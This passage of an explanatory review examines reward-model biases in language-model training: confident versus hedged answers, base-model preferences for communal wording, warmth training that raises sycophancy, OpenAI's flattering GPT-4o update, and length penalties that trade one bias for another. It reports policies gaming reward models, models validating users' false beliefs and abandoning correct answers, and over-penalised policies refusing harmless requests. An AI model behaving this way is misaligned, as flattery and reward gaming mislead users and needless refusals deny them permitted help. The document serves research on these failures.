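Unwarranted doubt did more damage at first, but players recovered from it completely. The effect of unwarranted confidence lasted longer, and players even began to rely more often on answers that Marvin had correctly hedged. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove people who weren't trying, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

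*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychological research that agrees with the lasting effect. Confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged is more resilient. An annotator who compares two answers once, without learning which was right, has no chance to lose trust in the confident answer, so the preference label would record the first impression.

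Rewarding hedges has its own risk, since a policy can game the judge by hedging systematically. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this in a system that trains a model to describe images. The system allows more uncertain phrases in longer descriptions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over the limit, so five extra phrases reduce a reward of 1 to about 0.61. This limits how often the model hedges, but doesn't measure whether a particular hedge was warranted.

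### Doubt about the question

All of these experiments assume that each question has one right answer, but many requests for advice don't have one. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish a model's lack of knowledge, which more training data can usually correct, from ambiguity in the input, which more data can't resolve. The earlier table's conditional advice about running responds to this kind of ambiguity.

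Fein and colleagues' ranking doesn't cover conditional answers, because a direct reply to the same question would be right for one user and wrong for another. If a reward model treats "if" and "it depends" as hedges, it will favour a guess over a complete answer. The experiments can't show whether reward models do this, or whether removing the hedging direction would help, because none of the test answers was conditional.

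A suitable test would use questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as "How long can I stay without a visa?" from someone who names their destination but not their nationality. It would compare an accurate conditional answer with a direct answer that is right for only some travellers. It could then supply the nationality and check that the preference reverses, since the user would now have to search the conditional answer for the part that applies to them.

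## Where a preference for warm wording comes from and what it costs

A reward model can favour warm or community-oriented wording even if the annotators who labelled its training data did not. Developers build reward models from existing language models, which already assign higher probabilities to some words than others as answers, and preference training may not remove those differences.

Three claims about warmth need different evidence: that people choose warm answers, that reward models score them higher, and that making a model warmer lowers its accuracy. Any of these could be true without the other two.

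### Agency and communion

In psychology, agency means a concern with one's own goals, including achievement, ability and control. Communion means a concern with relationships, including care, family and friendship. In 1966, David Bakan linked agency to an organism's existence as an individual and communion to its part in something larger. Psychologists have since related agency to competence and communion to warmth, two qualities by which people judge one another.

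Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models favour words about agency or words about communion. They used a dictionary that lists words such as "success" and "skills" under agency, and "love" and "friends" under communion. The dictionary sorts words by topic rather than tone, so its communion category is closer to community-oriented wording than to warmth.

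### Ranking words by reward

The researchers tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in the dictionary list as a complete answer. They then sorted the words by score and found the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. They did this for 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest.

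The method came from an earlier study by the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

The larger test found the same contrast. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference was of medium size, about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, since even the Llama-based models put more communion words than agency words at the top. In a search of the models' whole shared vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring answers for a Llama-based model included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. For a Gemma-based model, they included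 an average of five communion words and no agency words.

For the negative questions, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words relatively higher. A reward model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would also rank it highly as the worst thing in the world, so the scores depend on what the word means as an answer. The pattern did not reverse for some other values that Christian and colleagues tested. For example, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher for both kinds of question, which looks more like a general preference for those words than a value.

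These ten models differ in more than their base model, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion, and their developers used various datasets and training methods. The comparison alone therefore can't show that the base model caused the difference.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

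If the base models are the source, they should show the same pattern before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues asked a small Gemma model and a small Llama model the same 54 questions and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this reversed for negative questions. The pattern also appeared in the pretrained versions of both models, which had been trained only to predict text, so preference data can't have created the difference at that stage.

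The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing the words in advance. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward that would turn one model into another:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the first) + a constant

This ratio is unreliable for words that neither model would ever use, because two tiny probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand. The researchers therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

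score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Love" 40% of the time and Llama 10%, the average of p and q is 0.25 and the ratio q/p is also 0.25, so the score is 0.25 × log(0.25), or about −0.35. For a meaningless string with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion, the logarithm is five times as large, but the score is practically zero because the average probability is so small. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". Those ten words ranked highest by score.

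In a ranking of 85,517 words and word fragments by how much more Llama favored them than Gemma did, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second from last. The pair of asterisks that begins bold text came last, so Gemma's tendency to bold its answer set it apart from Llama even more than its preference for "Love" did. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

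### Adding preference data

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stabilised without closing.

Both models had moved towards the middle. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The preference data pushed the two models in opposite directions, whereas a general taste for community among annotators would have pushed both the same way. Most Skywork labels came from ArmoRM, which is one of the six Llama-based models in the study, so the dataset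 may carry some of Llama's preferences.

The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The choice of dataset made little difference. More pairs narrowed the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000. But a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 pairs.

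Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. The amount of data a developer needs therefore depends on the base model, the training method and the size of the original gap.

This means that a reward model could favour community-oriented wording even if annotators don't. Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject answers that emphasised community, but a Gemma-based reward model trained on a modest number of those pairs might keep some of its original leaning. This may or may not matter much for ordinary answers. A reward model that scores "Love" highly as an answer to what the greatest thing in the world is might still give a lower score to a reply about building a website if it included a paragraph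 about community. Christian and colleagues did not test that, or train a chat model on the scores. Scoring matched pairs of answers with and without community content, using their Llama-based and Gemma-based models, would test it directly.

### Do reward models score warm answers higher?

Evidence about single words doesn't settle whether reward models favour a warm tone. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* reports that words with positive sentiment scored higher than negative ones, but the words were answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a positive word was the better answer.

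Results for longer answers are mixed. One reward model tested by Sun and colleagues seemed to reward politeness, the models tested by Zhang and colleagues differed in whether they favoured affirmative openings, and those tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the more agreeable version less often than people did. Developers therefore have to measure whether their own reward model favours warmth. Differences between base models may partly explain the variation, although nobody has tested this for tone.

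### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied how a model changes once it becomes warmer, whatever the cause. They trained five models (Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) directly on warm answers, without a reward model.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a July 2025 preprint, describes using GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 answers in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Under the published instructions, GPT-4o had to write "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we". It also had to preserve every fact, add little length, and avoid emojis and new formatting. These restrictions kept out some of the features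 that often accompany warmth, such as the extra length and formatting of the cheerful answers on Arena.

But the instructions also asked GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, which goes beyond tone. A model that learns to validate feelings might also start to validate beliefs. The experiment can't separate the effect of validation from the effect of wording choices such as contractions and "we".

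After two passes through the data, the models answered questions from four tests in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm models made more errors on every test:

| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

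The average rise was 7.4 points in a regression that accounted for differences between models and tests. The paper's summary reports rises of 10 to 30 points, but this range is above the average for every test, so it must describe the worst combinations of model, test and wording.

For some of those combinations, the researchers added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the difference shrank to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness did not change the difference significantly.

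The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Without a false belief or an emotion, the gap in this analysis was already 6.8 points, so increased agreement with the user accounts for only about four of the 11 points. The rest reflects the warm models' general loss of accuracy.

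### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was the cause.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

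In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the training data. To make it, they had GPT-4o rewrite the warm answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. As in the double rewrites of Reber and colleagues, the second rewrite started from the first, so any stray changes from the first should be present in both versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, and they made fewer errors than the warm models under all conditions.

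The instructions for the cold answers also asked for concision, so the warm and cold answers differed in more than warmth. Training a model to be direct might improve its accuracy, which would exaggerate the difference between the warm and cold models. But it would not explain why the warm models did worse than the originals.

Finally, the researchers left the models unchanged and put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. Accuracy often fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The published version has a more cautious title than the preprint, with "can reduce accuracy" in place of "makes them less reliable".

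### The reply: eight prompts and three kinds of training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused most of the decline. Chatty, multi-turn conversations are unlike the short factual questions in the tests, so training on them could make a model worse at those questions whatever the tone. Their reply adds a version of the data that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, with the original answers unchanged.

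The paper first tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 8B, using eleven datasets covering mathematics, logic, programming, factual knowledge, medicine, safety, sycophancy and empathy. Four prompts ranged from no emotional language to making emotional connection the highest priority. One reproduced the earlier study's warm prompt. The other three made warmth conditional, for example by asking for directness on factual questions and brief sympathy on emotional ones.

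The earlier study's prompt had very different effects on the two models:

| Test | GPT-4o mini, minimal prompt | GPT-4o mini, warm prompt | Llama 8B, minimal prompt | Llama 8B, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama's gain in mathematics came from the prompt's detailed instructions, which may have helped it organise its reasoning. Its losses on TruthfulQA and MedQA are larger than any average loss in the original study. GPT-4o mini's loss on TriviaQA is harder to interpret, because the scoring required an exact match and a chatty answer can be marked wrong even when it is correct. The prompt that reserved sympathy for emotional questions kept GPT-4o mini at 90.4% on GSM8K and raised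 its TriviaQA score to 74.6%, but the model's counselling answers were less empathetic than with the minimal prompt.

The main experiment used training. Shi and colleagues collected 15,870 conversations from the same source as the original study and made three versions. One kept the original answers, one used warm rewrites, and one used an adaptive tone that was direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the request. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. These are averages across the three models:

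| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original answers lowered the models' accuracy as much, on average, as training on the warm ones, even though the warm answers made the models far more empathetic. The drop in accuracy in this experiment therefore can't be attributed to warmth.

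A second dataset of 4,803 examples matched the tests more closely, with many examples taken from the training portions of the datasets used for testing. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the adaptive answers. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed with either style, but warm training lowered the three models' honesty scores on MASK by 23, 9 and 13 points. MASK pressures a model to promote something false, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether it contradicts what it states in other contexts. The adaptive versions scored higher than the warm ones every time, although this may be because they also trained on firm corrections of users' mistakes.

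### Weighing the two studies

The reply shows that fine-tuning on old chat data can lower accuracy without any added warmth. It does not show that this happened in the original study, because the cold models were trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used about five times as many training examples as the original study, counting repeated passes, and twice the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Heavier training is more likely to damage a small model's existing abilities.

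The reply's explanation is quite plausible for Llama 8B, the only model that both studies trained. Its warm version was the only one whose score fell on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original study did not train a cold version of Llama 8B.

The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, while the reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. A model that has to pick a letter has little opportunity to comfort the user or soften a correction. The original study's warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions, so the reply's results on these tests don't conflict with it. The reply's sycophancy test used opinion questions, on which the untrained models already sided with the user about 95% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them more sycophantic.

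The reply's control also used the original answers without rewriting them. If the model that wrote the warm versions corrected mistakes or tidied up the reasoning, those improvements could have hidden harm from the warm tone. A fairer comparison would have one model rewrite every answer in both a neutral and a warm tone, and would then test the trained models on open questions that include false beliefs.

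The original study remains good evidence that its kind of warmth training lowers accuracy in free conversation, at least in the three larger models with a cold control, but it doesn't show that every way of making a model warmer does so. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training with a less agreeable persona made models warmer than their base versions and improved safety, though their MMLU scores fell modestly. To some extent, then, a model can become warmer without becoming more compliant.

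The result for sadness is less certain. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions, and this did not consistently widen the gap between warm and untrained models. On TriviaQA, for example, emotional remarks lowered accuracy by 5 points for the warm Llama model and 4 for the untrained one, but by 1 point for the warm DeepSeek model and 4 for the untrained one. But these tests combine all four emotions and use a different kind of warm training.

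Neither study's main experiment used a reward for warmth, the mechanism most relevant to preference data. Shi and colleagues tried this in a single run, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based mainly on a language model's ratings of empathy. Its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. The run had no neutral reward for comparison, so it is also open to the reply's objection to the original study.

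### What people choose, and the GPT-4o update

The evidence that people choose warmer answers is mixed. Encouragement gained votes in some of the seven preference datasets and lost them in others, while Arena's voters slightly favoured a cheerful tone. *HumT DumT* (2025), by contrast, reports that the chosen answers in the preference data it examined were less human-like, less warm and more socially distant than the rejected ones. For greetings, however, people preferred something like "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query."

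The study measured warmth by how much more probability a language model assigns to a text after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Ibrahim and colleagues used the same measure to track their training, and confirmed with human ratings that their warm models seemed warmer. But when Shi and colleagues asked people which of two answers was more empathetic, the measure matched their choice on only 31% of pairs, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The measure may work better for large changes in style than for the small differences between two ordinary answers, so the finding that people prefer less warmth is rather uncertain.

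OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

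Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

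This is stronger evidence that users can reward agreement than that they reward warmth. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a separate test of each change, so how much the feedback signal contributed is unknown. The company said it would be prepared to block future releases over a model's behaviour even when users' reactions looked good.

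## How a penalty on one bias can strengthen another

Most of the corrections described so far target one feature, and researchers usually judge them by whether the reward model still responds to that feature. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this check is not enough, because a policy that can no longer gain from one bias may exploit another. They call this reward bias substitution and produced an example by penalising long answers.

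### A length penalty in training

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward came from the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, one of the strongest available, minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 8, an answer lost 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt, here four, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They trained four models at each penalty (0, 4 and 8), starting from different random seeds.

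They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA the models answered in their own words and stated how likely they were to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
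| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the models with the strongest penalty got far more of the open questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they had started, so the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, caused the change. The changes at λ = 4 are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. At λ = 8 they are clear, although the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, suggesting the four models differed considerably.

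Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Most of this increase came from a 15-point drop in accuracy, while confidence rose by only four points.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging. Reward models already favour confident wording, and a hedge makes a response longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 the penalty subtracts roughly 0.7 points, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for expressing doubt.

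This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They did not count hedges in the models' ordinary answers, and stating a probability of 84% is different from writing in a confident tone. A confident tone also does not explain why the models gave more wrong answers. The researchers doubt that the penalised models refused more questions, but did not measure refusals. They used only one chat model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

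The reward model had other biases that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit that tested 17 features by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with 10 of these features, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official, even though an LLM judge preferred answers without them.

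### Two correlated features

A simplified model shows how a correction for length can change confidence without touching the reward for confidence. Suppose that a reward model's score is

score = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality

with each feature measured in standard deviations. If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, the formula for the optimal policy gives exact results. Removing the length term changes the average answer as follows:

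- length changes by −a/β
- confidence changes by −(correlation between length and confidence) × a/β
- quality changes by −(correlation between length and quality) × a/β

Suppose a and β are both 0.1. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and of 0.2 with quality. Removing the length bonus shortens the average answer by one standard deviation, raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers quality by 0.2. Confidence rises even though its bonus, b, is unchanged, because the length bonus had kept confidence down by favouring long, hedged answers.

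If longer answers were instead more confident, the same correction would lower confidence. The effect depends on how the features correlate in the starting model's answers, so a developer who tests the correction on other answers won't see this effect.

### Corrections measured on a fixed set

Developers typically estimate a bias on a fixed set of answers. For length, they measure how much the score rises as answers get longer while the other features stay constant, and subtract that amount. This guarantees that the corrected score no longer depends on length within that set. But training moves the policy towards answers outside the set, where the correction may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

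Lamparth and colleagues found such a mismatch in a correction published by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts that curve from the scores. Lamparth's group tested the correction on the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for hedging. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, and each reward model picked the best of the 64.

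Across all answers, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. However, picking the best of 64 answers only requires comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five models.

Correcting a reward model's scores for length can create a preference for short answers that the model didn't have. Suppose that answers to quick factual questions average 50 words and score 1, while answers to essay requests average 500 words and score 4. Among answers to the same prompt, length doesn't affect the score. The overall trend is still three points per 450 words. Subtracting that trend lowers an answer's score by about 0.67 points relative to an answer to the same prompt that is 100 words shorter.

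The correction had mixed effects on the chosen answers. In length-adjusted comparisons against answers chosen without it, answers chosen with it won 48.7% and 48.2% of the time for two reward models, and 50.4% and 51.2% for two others. It also lowered one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a length direction from the reward models' activations, the approach Fein and colleagues used for hedging, worked better. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five models, but for the Allen Institute's model they won only 46.2% of the time.

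### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained with it to one trained without it. They check whether true quality changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
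| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the length-penalty experiment as harmful substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy standing in for true quality and stated confidence as the other spurious feature.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature was useful, as a numbered list is in instructions for changing a tyre. A developer can tell which by applying only part of the correction. The full correction was too strong if half of it improves quality, but if no fraction does, removing the feature itself lowered quality.

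The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. If a length penalty also made unnecessary lists rarer and left quality the same, the result would count as neutral substitution in the table, though many developers would welcome it.

### Different outcomes with identical test results

The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses each answer's true quality. Adding more answers or features to the test doesn't help if the test ignores what the trained policy writes.

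The outcome of a penalty also depends on the starting model. For example, suppose a hypothetical reward model gives two points for a long answer, one for a right answer and one for a confident answer. A developer removes the two points for length and checks the result on a fixed set in which every combination of the three features is equally common. The developer finds that length no longer affects the score and that right answers still get their point.

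The developer then trains two chat models with β at 1. Each of them starts by writing two kinds of answer equally often:

- Model X's long answers are confident and wrong, and its short answers are confident and right.
- Model Y's long answers are hedged and right, and its short answers are confident and wrong.

The formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

| | Right answers, trained without the correction | Right answers, trained with it | Confident answers, trained without it | Confident answers, trained with it |
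|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 27% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

The correction succeeds for model X but causes a harmful substitution for model Y. Both cases have the same results on the fixed set because they share the reward model, the correction and the test answers. The proof has the same structure, with four starting models that lead to four different outcomes.

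In the proof's example of substitution, the second spurious feature becomes weaker. This fits the broad definition of substitution, but when one bias replaces another, the second is usually expected to become stronger. Reversing the sign of one correlation in the construction makes the second feature stronger, so the theorem also holds under a narrower definition that requires this.

### What the theorem assumes

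The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Test scores on fixed answers can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n selection and at 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. The experiment used other reward models to measure quality. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but it can't confirm that a correction worked.

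The proof also requires the fixed set to differ from the starting model's own answers. If the set is a large sample of those answers, a developer who knows β can weight each one by e^(score/β) and estimate the result of training in advance. In the example above, this would reveal the difference between the two models. The estimate is poor when training makes rare answers common, because the sample will contain few of them.

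Another assumption is that each feature can vary while the others stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for features that count items, such as bullet points, headers or exclamation marks, because a ten-word answer cannot contain 12 bullet points. Recording only whether an answer contains a list reduces the problem.

Someone also has to decide which features are spurious. Length often carries some information about quality, and the formal definition would then classify it as relevant, so a shift towards longer answers wouldn't count as substitution. The classification also uses only averages. A policy could start hedging on easy questions and stop hedging on hard ones without changing its average confidence, even though its hedges would be much less useful.

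According to a second theorem, measuring the answers of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the fact that those measurements define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is measuring true quality, which developers can do for trivia or arithmetic but not easily for a letter of condolence.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success.

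| Evidence about the resulting answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not measure the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement isolated the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

Two of the five failures come from the best-of-64 tests, including one for the method that Lamparth had developed with Fein and colleagues. Another involves a correction that balances the training data so that chosen answers no longer exceed rejected ones in length. When Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way, its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model. An LLM judge ranked them above the uncorrected policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and below in 45%.

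The 12 works in the middle row include the original two-head reward model and versions of counterfactual augmentation. They may well have succeeded. A few reported the length of the resulting answers and one reported refusals, but none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature a length penalty seems most likely to change.

Researchers still need these measurements when they correct several biases together. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) introduces a method for removing several biases at once, including those that a simple correlation would miss. Lamparth and colleagues list its outcome as undetermined because its results don't distinguish bias removal from general improvement on the tasks.

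They also point to a side effect of Wang and colleagues' reweighted training data, which was meant to reduce style bias. On safety questions where the better answer had the more elaborate style, the reward model's accuracy fell by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which annotators preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal, so the reward model shifted towards favouring refusals of harmless requests. This could be substitution or overcorrection, and nobody trained a policy with the resulting reward model.

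The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a correction should:

- train a policy briefly with the corrected reward model, or use it to pick the best of several answers, and report the change in quality
- report changes in features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families
- report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction, since a narrower spread has the same effect as a larger β
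- try partial corrections if quality does not improve
- estimate the bias on more than one set of answers, such as one judged by people and one judged by a language model.

The length-penalty experiment meets the first two recommendations but not the third. The researchers also note that their list of features is incomplete and that the penalty could have affected hedging, politeness or formatting too. Even if a correction passes every test, that rules out substitution only among the features measured.

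### Recent reward models that penalise long answers

Developers have corrected some reward models for length before release by selecting training data that doesn't favour wordy answers. Fein and colleagues found that several of these models now wrongly favour short answers.

The researchers used school mathematics problems because a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether or not it had been expanded.

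The older OpenAssistant model chose correct solutions more often when they were long. Several newer models chose long correct solutions less often than short ones, so they sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to how the training data was selected. That explanation is likely but hard to confirm without training the same models on unselected data. Removing a length direction from the activations narrowed the gap between long and short correct solutions for both the old and new models.

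The newer models don't always penalise length. In the best-of-64 tests on general prompts, before any correction, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. The mathematics test, by contrast, used solutions that a language model had padded. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people tend to reject padding too, so a small penalty for it may be reasonable, but it should be smaller than the penalty for a wrong answer.

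A developer who adds a length penalty to one of these reward models could therefore penalise wordiness twice. The experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model used one of the Skywork reward models trained on this kind of data.

### Lists, hedging and warmth

Lamparth and colleagues tested only a length penalty, so its side effects are better evidence about hedging than about lists or warmth. Hedging adds words and reward models already penalise it, so there is a clear reason to expect a length penalty to reduce it. But a length penalty can also make a policy more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with a length penalty developed overcautious refusals, although that test did not measure how often the unpenalised policy refused. Refusals and confident guesses can both be short, and which one a policy learns may depend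 on the reward model.

The reverse correction, stopping a reward model from penalising hedges, might also have a side effect by leading the policy to write longer answers. Fein and colleagues' tests could not reveal this because they covered only reward models.

Lists tend to appear in longer answers in Arena's data, so a length penalty would probably make lists less common. A penalty on lists might encourage bold text or headings instead, because many reward models favour those too. The OffsetBias reward model's preferences for bold text and lists moved in opposite directions, but that was a change in the model's scores, not in what a trained policy writes.

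The closest evidence on warmth concerns sycophancy. In the length-penalty experiment, the researchers challenged the models' correct answers and counted how often the models abandoned them. The rate was 58% without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, so the penalty had no clear effect. The original model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which may have left little room for an increase.

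Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing tactfully may take more words. If so, a length penalty could favour agreement, but these data are observational, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts had no reliable association with length.

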